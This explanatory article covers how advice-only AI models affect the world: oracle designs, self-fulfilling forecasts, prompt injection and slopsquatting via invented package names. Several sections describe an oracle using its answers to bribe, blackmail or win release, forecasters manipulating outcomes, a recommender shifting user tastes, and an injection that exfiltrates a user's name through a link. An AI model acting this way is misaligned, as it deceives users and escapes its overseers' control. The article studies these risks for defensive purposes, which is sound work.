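# How AI models that only give advice still affect the world

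## What an advisory model is, and how its text becomes an effect

An advisory model is an AI model designed to produce answers and take no actions of its own. Examples include a support-desk assistant that drafts replies for staff and a chatbot that offers a second opinion on a diagnosis. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and generate new text in response to a prompt. An advisory model has no tools, so it cannot send the email it drafts or order the test it recommends. What happens next depends on the person or program that receives the text.

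The idea predates chatbots. Older writing on AI safety calls such a system an oracle. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry in a community encyclopaedia, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The hope was that a very capable machine would be safer if it could only answer questions. People have long disputed how much safer it would be, but the entry points out that an oracle is not causally isolated from the world, because it has an output channel. There would be no reason to build an oracle if nobody took in its answers.

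Advisory models are usually contrasted with AI agents. According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, agents sense their surroundings, act on them with some autonomy, and use tools when a task calls for it. In an agent, according to a guide to attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, software prompts a model, processes the output (for example, to pick a function and run it), puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats. So the model inside an agent produces text, just as an advisory model does, but the surrounding software treats some of that text as commands.

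A language model without tools can still affect the world through its recommendations. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey (2025)* states the common view that a model must be able to call tools to take actions, which is a fair description of how engineers build agents. However, the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments" and lists recommendations among them. The *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that recommendations become decisions once something applies them automatically. A customer can therefore turn an adviser into a decision-maker by removing a review step, without the model's developer changing anything or knowing about it.

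### A term borrowed from computer security

In computer security, a side channel is a way of learning a secret from incidental features of a running program. NIST's glossary entry for *side channel* gives execution time, memory and power consumption as examples. If a chip takes slightly longer to process some keys than others, an attacker who can time it precisely can learn something about the key, even if the encryption itself is sound.

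Language models have side channels in this sense too. Many chatbots send a reply piece by piece as they generate it. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of each packet visible to anyone watching the network. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers on those sizes and timings to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. For most of the models it tested, the classifiers scored above 98% on the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of detection on which a perfect classifier scores 100%.

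For an advisory model, a side channel is a route from the model's output to an effect that the system's design does not count as an action. The output is the ordinary, visible reply, and no secret has to leak. The designers have left out a consumer, meaning anything that takes in the output and does something with it, such as a person, a program, a memory store or a training run. A side channel in the security sense is also a path the designers did not account for, but security researchers worry about what an observer can learn, while the concern here is what the output can change.

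### One sentence and where it goes

Suppose a shop gives its staff an advisory model for questions about store policy, and the model outputs "You may refund damaged orders up to 500 dollars" when the shop's limit is 50 dollars.

The sentence first appears on a screen. If nobody reads it, it may well have no further effect. But displaying a reply can itself have effects, because a program has to turn the text into something visible. If a reply contains the address of an image, that program may fetch the image without anyone clicking. The refund sentence contains no such address, so displaying it only makes it visible to a clerk.

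A shop clerk might read the model's advice and refund a customer 300 dollars. Or the clerk might pay out nothing that day, but come to think the shop is generous and tell a new colleague so. The second effect is slower and much harder to trace.

A script can take the clerk's place by asking the model for the limit, extracting the number from the reply and copying it into the refund system's settings. NIST lists this kind of output handling, in which a command built from model output runs without human supervision, among the weak points of AI applications.

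A model's text can also have an effect through a memory store. By default, a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, because its weights, the numerical settings that training produced, stay fixed. Persistent memory works around this with software that saves notes or transcripts from one session and loads them into the model's input in later ones. If the shop's assistant saves the mistaken note "refund limit: 500", a different clerk who asks about a broken lamp next month gets an answer based on that note, which by then looks like a record.

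Finally, the developer may use the shop's conversations to train the next version of the model. If the wrong figure appears in them often enough, the new model may produce it without a note to prompt it, including for other shops.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, gave an early list of such routes. They asked what a language model has in place of an actuator, the part of a machine that moves things, and named four causal pathways from its text to the world:

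1. People put generated text directly on web pages.
2. Users ask an assistant for a plan and then carry it out.
3. Other software takes the text as input.
4. People's thinking shifts, for instance when they first learn of a concept from an assistant.

From this they concluded that the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree. In their view, the models of 2023 lacked feedback from the effects of their output. A person who pushes a door feels it move, whereas a new generation of a model came along only about once a year, and little of what its predecessor had caused fed back into training. They foresaw three ways to close this feedback loop, each tighter than the one before. Developers might leave published model output in the training data they scrape from the web, fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) on its own conversations with users, or update it continuously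 from users' responses.

The list leaves out saved notes, which need no retraining and shorten the loop to the time between two sessions. According to the paper, a deployed model's own output becomes part of its input and the model does not distinguish the two, which is why notes work so well as a route.

Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that tighter loops would lead models to learn to change the world to fit their predictions. They drew on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that brains reduce the gap between predicted and actual sensations partly by acting on the world. This argument is theoretical and no experiment supports it, but the list of routes does not depend on it.

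### Defining an effect

"Effect" needs a definition that does not depend on anyone's view of what the model is up to. Let Y be some outcome of interest, let a be the answer, and let blank be an empty reply. The effect of a on Y is then

E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | do(blank)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over the ways things might go. The do(...) notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the answer directly, whatever would normally have produced it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis (2018)* uses a contrast of the same form for a social programme. It takes how common depressive symptoms would be if every unemployed worker were invited to a job-search workshop, and subtracts how common they would be if every worker got a booklet of tips instead.

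As an invented example, suppose the shop has 40 damaged orders in a week, and let Y be the total it refunds for them. If the model returns a blank, the clerk looks in the handbook and pays 50 dollars on each order, so Y is 2,000 dollars. If the model returns the wrong limit, there is a 75% chance that the clerk trusts it and pays an average of 120 dollars per order, or 4,800 in total. Otherwise the clerk checks the handbook and the total is still 2,000. The expected total is then 0.75 × 4,800 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 4,100 dollars, so the effect of the wrong answer, compared with a blank, is 4,100 − 2,000 = 2,100 dollars.

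If the script, which never checks the handbook, replaces the clerk and refunds again average 120 dollars, the total is certain to be 4,800 dollars and the effect rises to 2,800. The model and its sentence are the same as before, so anyone who studied only the model would have missed the extra 700 dollars.

The shop needs do(a) because something else may drive both the answer and the outcome, which would make it misleading to compare weeks in which the answer appeared with weeks in which it did not. After a storm, for example, more parcels arrive broken, so staff ask about refunds more often, and refunds would rise even without the model's answer. In a plain comparison, the storm's effect would look like the model's. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making (2025)* explains that an intervention avoids this problem by setting a variable from outside, which cuts its links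 to whatever normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism in place. The shop could do this by tossing a coin each week to decide whether staff see the answer or a blank.

Using a blank response as the baseline is a choice, and a blank response has consequences of its own. The clerk would spend a few minutes with the handbook, and someone asking about chest pain might call a doctor or do nothing. Effects are also not always harms. If the model had given the correct limit, it would have saved the clerk time without affecting refunds.

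### What steers the effect

Everything so far concerns the route that carries an output to an effect. What pushes the effect in one direction or another is a separate matter, and the same 500-dollar answer could have any of four sources of steering behind it:

- Plain error: the training data contained another shop's policy, and the model reproduced that shop's figure.
- An outsider's instructions: a customer's complaint letter, which the model took in as background, included a line of white-on-white text telling any AI to quote a limit of 500 dollars.
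- The training objective: human raters preferred answers that pleased the person asking, so training pushed the model towards generous figures.
- An aim of the model: the model gives the high figure because larger refunds would further some goal it pursues, such as winning customers' approval.

The training objective matters more when a model makes forecasts, because a prediction can help make itself true, and training for accuracy can reward that. The counterfactual oracle of 2017 and the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) are both attempts to remove that incentive.

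The script pays out on the 500-dollar figure in all four cases because it has no information about where the number came from. A route can therefore do harm even when the model has no aims, so proving that a model has none doesn't show that its answers are safe to act on. Steering still matters a good deal, because stray errors may partly cancel out, as when one shop is told 500 and another 5. An outsider's instruction pushes every answer the same way, and the outsider can rewrite it when a filter starts to catch it.

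Outsiders can do this through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because a language model receives the user's question, the developer's instructions and the text of a fetched document as one run of text, and has no reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. NIST points out that the attacker in these cases is a third party and that the person harmed is often the user.

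NIST describes a demonstration in which researchers planted text that instructed a chatbot to coax the user into revealing their name and then pass it to the attacker. The chatbot could do this by contacting the attacker's web address itself or by suggesting a link with the name built into it. The second method works even for a model without tools, because the model only has to write the link and the user clicks it. In March 2025, NIST judged that no existing defence gave full protection and that developers may do better to design their systems on the assumption that prompt injections can happen.

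Identifying the source of steering is harder than finding the route, because a transcript that contains "500 dollars" looks the same whatever the source. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a test by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose the shop changed its refund system so that quoting a high limit led to smaller payouts. A model that had merely picked up the wrong figure would keep giving it. If the model instead changed its answers to keep payouts high, the payouts would no longer look like a by-product. The change would point to either the training objective or an aim of the model, but it would not show which.

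## Two oracle designs from 2017, and forecasts that change their own outcome

Early proposals for safe oracles confined the machine to a sealed box, cut off from networks and equipment, with a single channel for its answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed methods for controlling such a machine and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Even in a perfect box, a sufficiently capable oracle could use its answers to bribe or blackmail its keepers, or could answer ordinary questions in ways that eventually led to its release.

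### Tools, agents and a rule about pixels

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research charity that worked on AI risk. Karnofsky thought the charity had neglected the most familiar kind of advisory software, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. The program has no overall goal that it could advance by tricking the user.

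In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity P. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the calculation, the likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can nearly always choose which of these second steps to write, so Karnofsky expected that even very capable AI could run as a tool.

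This is a reason to expect that a tool's answers won't be tricks, but the answers still have effects. Gwern (2016) pointed out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people ask for directions in order to drive, so a popular route-finder changes the traffic. It can make driving in an area worse by sending each driver down the road that looks quickest for that driver alone. A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised the related problem that people may follow a complicated plan without understanding the reason for each step.

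Gwern mainly argued that tools tend to be a temporary stage. If a person's review takes up half the time of every decision, no improvement to the software can more than double the speed, so the obvious next step is to remove the reviewer. Gwern added that acting makes a system better at answering, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to compute. A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same progression at work, which was to write something that answers a question and then, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The agents NIST described in 2025, in which software runs what a model writes, fit this prediction well.

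Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, accepted that agents would be more competitive but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that however capable a safe system is, someone will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere. Byrnes proposed stopping at oracles, with a rule that outside auditors might be able to check: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He assumed that engineers had already made oracles honest and non-manipulative. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

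The rule is easier to state than a limit on how much impact an agent may have. But it constrains only the machine, and a commenter objected that people who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. The rule also doesn't require the viewer to be a person, so a script could read the screen instead.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for designs that would remain safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent and had every reason to escape. They modelled the oracle as making a single choice from a menu of outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Most of these end the episode. The last, e, is an answer that would eventually cause people to release the oracle, which brings the largest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward therefore chooses e.

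Their counterfactual oracle removes the reward for doing so. An operator asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle outputs a number o. Occasionally, at random, an event E called an erasure occurs. In an erasure nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The rest of the time the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. In symbols, the reward is

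R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a way of marking forecasts that gives the highest expected mark to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one.

It takes only a few lines to show what this oracle should answer. Its expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure. The answer cannot change the probability, because a random draw decides it. Nor can the answer change F in an erasure, because nobody reads it. Let m stand for E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. With squared error as the score,

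E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (m − o)²

The variance term measures how unpredictable F is and doesn't depend on o. The other term is zero when o = m and negative otherwise, so the best answer is m = E(F | E).

The same holds for any scoring rule of the form S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is a smooth, strictly convex curve. The expected score is the height at m of the line tangent to the curve at o. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

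The escape answer e now gets the oracle no reward. If there is an erasure, nobody reads e, and the automatic system scores it as a poor forecast. If there is no erasure, people read e, but by then the oracle has received zero reward and shut down.

All of this depends on the automatic system being able to establish the right answer without human help, and on the oracle being unable to manipulate that system. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer that question usefully only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Operators must also avoid putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then be a forecast for a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

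### The low-bandwidth oracle

The other design in the 2017 paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the possible answers instead of changing the reward. The oracle may choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that.

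People always read this oracle's answers, so it can help with questions that no automatic system could score. For example, L could be a list of research projects that a funder is choosing between. The funder can back the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

But reading the answer can also change which answer is right. If L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, investors may buy shares in the company the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same as if the oracle had returned a blank. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome it was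 supposed to predict.

The operators must also reward each answer separately. An oracle with a stake in later rewards could spread a harmful message over several harmless-looking replies, and two oracles could do the same together. Suppose the operators trust any 5-bit message, of which there are 32, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. They have vetted the 32 possible messages for each half but not the 1,024 combinations, one of which could get both oracles released. Splitting the question is safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

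### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment with the counterfactual design. They trained a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became

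actual = 0.7x + 0.6p

where x is what the company would have made without a forecast and p is the forecast. Company 20 would have made 6. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. Once the network has learned x exactly, publishing a forecast of x leads to a profit of 1.3x. For company 1, the forecast is 25 and the company makes 32.5.

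An obvious remedy is to retrain the model on what happened after publication. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not do this, but their formula shows how it would go for company 20. Each round's forecast is the profit from the round before:

| Round | Forecast | Actual profit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 7.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 7.80 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 | 0.39 |
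| Limit | 10.50 | 10.50 | 0 |

The forecasts approach 10.5, where the forecast equals the profit it produces (p = 4.2 + 0.6p). The errors shrink in every round, so someone who looked only at accuracy would see a model steadily improving, even as its influence on the profit grows. A forecast of 6 raises the profit by 1.8 over the 6 the company would have made with no forecast, and a forecast of 10.5 raises it by 4.5. To leave the profit at 6, the oracle would have to forecast 3, half the actual profit, so no published forecast for this company is both accurate and without effect.

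### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of this situation. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that judges an applicant likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic and share prices also influence what they predict.

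Ordinary machine learning fits a model to a fixed set of outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the outcomes depend on the model in use, and they define a stable point as a model that best fits the outcomes it causes. Retraining a stable model on those outcomes returns the same model. For company 20, the stable point is the forecast of 10.5.

Retraining does not always lead to a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single one if

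ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far outcomes move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. In the company example ε is 0.6, and each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 10.5 by 0.6. If investors reacted twice as strongly, ε would be 1.2 and the forecasts would grow without limit, from 6 to 11.4 to 17.88 and so on.

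Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of 1 leaves the road clear, so the retrained model forecasts 0. That forecast fills the road, so the next model forecasts 1 again. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which retraining alternates forever.

Later work has mostly tried to make retraining reach a stable point more often and faster. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that training on data from several earlier rounds, rather than only the latest, reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes finding a stable point as the first algorithmic goal.

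Stability is a modest goal. A stable forecast fits the world it has helped to make, but that world may be a bad one. Stable models can also predict poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest expected error when each model is scored on the outcomes it causes.

### What a predictor gains by changing the world

With retraining, a predictor drifts towards a self-fulfilling forecast even though nothing chose that forecast. A predictor that accounts for its own influence can instead choose whichever forecast will score best once people have reacted to it.

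In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the public forecast is 50%, and its chance of heads rises by one percentage point for every ten points added to the forecast. The stable forecast, which matches the chance of heads it produces, is about 72.2%. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.2000 against 0.2006, although the true chance is then only 72.5%. The exaggerated forecast is a little less accurate, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

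Proper scoring rules are meant to prevent exaggeration, but they fail here because most of the theory behind them assumes that a forecast cannot affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated that assumption outright in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens without it. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out, so an honest forecast is the same as a stable point. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they found situations where exactly one honest forecast exists and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, setting aside forecasts that give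 some outcome a probability of zero.

Their example of a bank run shows how much can depend on this. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast p of the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react, so that the actual chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the system publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance of a run matches it. With squared error as the score, forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected error of 0.09, so the score doesn't favour the one that makes a run unlikely. A forecast of 100% has the lowest expected error of any forecast, 0.054, because publishing it makes the actual chance of a run 94.6%. A system that only minimised its expected error would therefore announce that a run was certain, and so make one very likely, without any ill will towards the bank.

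To see how large the problem is in less contrived cases, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, in which the forecast influenced the outcome in a simple linear way. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's five probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. These are toy worlds, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts influence their outcomes, but errors of that size would matter to most users.

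A better scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome, some rule makes the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But the reward for precision under that rule varies enormously with the probability being forecast. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to honest, and the remaining error grows with the forecaster's influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation for yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits.

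Another remedy is to change how the system learns. If training holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast, as retraining does, it never rewards the forecast for changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, but which honest forecast they reach depends on the starting point. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10% from any first forecast below 60% and at 90% from any above it, so the bank's survival would depend on the first model's forecast.

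Developers can also lose this protection by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) considered a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve by learning users' tastes, or by shifting those tastes towards something easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it were absent, and they warn that a change to the learning algorithm or the training set-up can make the system start acting on it. Engineers who change a training method to gain accuracy may therefore start rewarding influence over users without meaning to.

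A developer cannot tell from past data which kind of predictor they have. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who both worked on the scoring-rule paper, call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its own prediction, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. On historical records, which the oracle's predictions did not influence, both kinds give the same answers and earn the same scores. Their answers could differ only after release. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason for hope, because reporting one's estimates takes less computation than working out which report would score best. But they knew of no training method that would reliably make an oracle consequence-blind, which the later Scientist AI proposal tries to do.

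### Where the two designs fall short

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, so it is wrong about the actual future whenever reading it changes the outcome. It can still help a town decide whether to evacuate, because the town needs to know how high the river will rise and how many people would drown without a warning. But a central bank cannot use it to learn how markets will react to a forecast the bank is about to publish.

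Erasures are also hard to maintain. They have to be rare for the oracle to be very useful, but the oracle learns only from them, so training is slow and expensive. Each erasure also leaves someone without an answer, and Hudson and Treutlein expect that operators would ask again in different words. The reward for the erased answer would then depend on what happens after people have read a very similar one, which would bring back the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

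A second oracle elsewhere has the same effect, even if neither operator breaks a rule. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but people will still read the other's. In the company example, suppose investors react in the usual way to whichever forecast they see. If one oracle's answer disappears, company 20 makes 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other oracle's forecast, so that is the first oracle's best answer. The same holds the other way round, and both conditions are met only when both oracles forecast 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast that each was designed to avoid.

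The low-bandwidth design avoids these difficulties because it needs no erasures, but it depends on people knowing which answers are safe and which questions concern outcomes that the answer will not change. It also limits how much people can learn from the oracle.

Both designs address only one source of steering, the oracle's incentive to manipulate. Neither controls what readers do with an answer or corrects an honest mistake. Armstrong and O'Rourke's safe list excludes answers that might get the oracle released. A company's name would easily qualify for the list, but a program that invests a pension fund's savings in whichever company the oracle names could still lose the money.

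## Generated code that gets run: invented package names

Developers run code written by language models every day. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found 302,600 commits (saved changes to a project's code) by AI coding tools in 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The study counted only commits that carried an explicit trace of the tool, so the true number is higher.

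Most programs rely on packages, pieces of reusable code that a developer installs by name from a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist, which researchers call a package hallucination. The error alone wastes a few minutes of the developer's time. But anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, publish malware under them and wait for developers to install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

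### From a suggestion to running code

Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, gives the example of a developer who asks an assistant for a tool that checks JavaScript code. The assistant suggests unused-imports, when the real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The suggestion then takes effect in four steps:

1. The answer contains the line `npm install unused-imports`. The developer pastes it into a terminal, or other software runs it.
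2. The package manager, the program that carries out such commands, looks the name up in the registry. If nobody has published a package under that name, the command fails with an error. If someone has, the registry returns that person's files. The lookup only matches names, so it cannot detect that the developer meant a different package.
3. The package manager copies the files onto the machine. Some packages include a script that runs at this point, for example to compile code. A malicious script can use the opportunity to steal passwords and access keys.
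4. The developer's program loads the package and calls its functions, which run with whatever access the program has.

The package unused-imports turned out to be malicious, and in early February 2026 it was still getting 233 downloads a week. Durnas notes that some of these downloads may have come from outdated documentation, and that nobody can prove the attacker chose the name with AI models in mind.

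Step 3 changed in July 2026, when version 12 of npm stopped running install scripts unless the developer allows them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Attackers can still use step 4. In August, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages with plausible names within 48 hours. Their malware needed no install script because it started when a program loaded the package. A month later, *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) described indexed-btree, an imitation of the real package sorted-btree with malware inside one of its ordinary functions. The imitation had been downloaded millions of times.

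A person may be involved only at the first step, or not at all. A build server assembles and tests a program whenever someone changes it. It installs whatever packages the project's files list, so it requests any invented name in those files again at every build. A notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, often has install lines in its first block, and someone who presses "run all" may never read them. A coding agent runs commands itself. Many agents show an approval prompt first, but users can turn it off, and then nobody checks the name before the agent installs the package. Agents also make up names for things other than packages. OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers used invented resource names to make coding assistants install malicious code.

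### How often models invent names

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of invented package names. It tested 16 of the best coding models of early 2024. About 5% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with about 21% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 names in all. Slopsquatting relies on the same names recurring, and about 45% of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt. Many also sound plausible. According to Durnas, 38% of the invented names in this study fused two real ones, as in express-mongoose.

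In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures, though some articles still quote them. For the earlier versions, Churilov compared names with old lists of packages. Churilov also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for use inside a program.

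For the new version, Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the answer to catch names registered in the meantime.

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
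|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention and the lowest per answer because it declined to answer or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024. The large gap between open and commercial models has gone, at least for the one open model tested. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked models to list the packages their code needed, while Churilov took names only from the answers themselves. The 2024 questions have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the newer models' training data, in which case the new rates would understate how often the models invent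 package names. The rates are also for models answering from memory, and an agent that searches the registry before writing code might do much better.

All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that they learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by an informal name, or that they apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. An attacker who registers one of these names can reach users of four companies' models. Registering a name is free, and Churilov's whole survey cost about 1,160 dollars in model fees.

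### From invented names to harm

Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name in 2.75% of its answers, or about 27 in every 1,000. Churilov also found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.3 in every 1,000 answers, but this would be close to meaningless as an estimate of how many answers lead to a malicious package.

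The expected number of malicious installations per answer is a sum over all the invented names:

Σ fᵢ × mᵢ × qᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often name i appears per answer, mᵢ is the chance that malware is available under that name when the install command runs, and qᵢ is the chance that a person or program runs the command. Multiplying the averages gives the right total only if the three quantities are unrelated across names. An attacker has a strong incentive to claim the names that appear most often, which would make mᵢ higher where fᵢ is higher.

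In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names are less than 5% of all the invented names but account for 42% of the mentions. Each shared name appeared about 26 times on average, against 1.7 times for the rest, so an attacker who claimed one would reach, on average, about 15 times as many answers as one who claimed any other invented name. There is little sign that attackers have claimed shared names yet. People registered one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1% of each group. The registries also block some of the names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of 109 shared Python names, its security team replied that its rules left 41 of them open to registration.

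The 1% also counts all registrations, many of which are harmless. Researchers and defenders register names to keep attackers out. Of the 25 new packages, one had carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

In another respect, the 1% is too low because it covers only names that were unregistered when the model wrote them. If an attacker had published malware under a name before April, the package existed, so the name did not count as invented. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

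Among the 24 registered names outside the shared set, the median delay before registration was 89 days. Someone who ran the model's code the day it was written would usually have got an error message, but running the saved code months later could have installed a stranger's package. Neither Churilov nor Spracklen and colleagues measured how often people run the install lines they receive, so qᵢ is unknown.

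Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Published names were no more likely to be registered than comparable unpublished ones, but the groups were so small that the test could reliably detect only a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to over 10%.

In each case the model makes the same mistake, writing an invented package name in a line of text. Once an outsider registers that name, they control what the package does and can change it later without any contact with the model or its users.

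### A name that nobody planted

An invented name can also spread without an attacker. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one to a commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files that coding agents load and follow) to a public project. At least two of them included instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

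Other developers copied the project, including its instructions. About 100 of the copies kept the file in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen, a security researcher at the company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 projects, none of them major.

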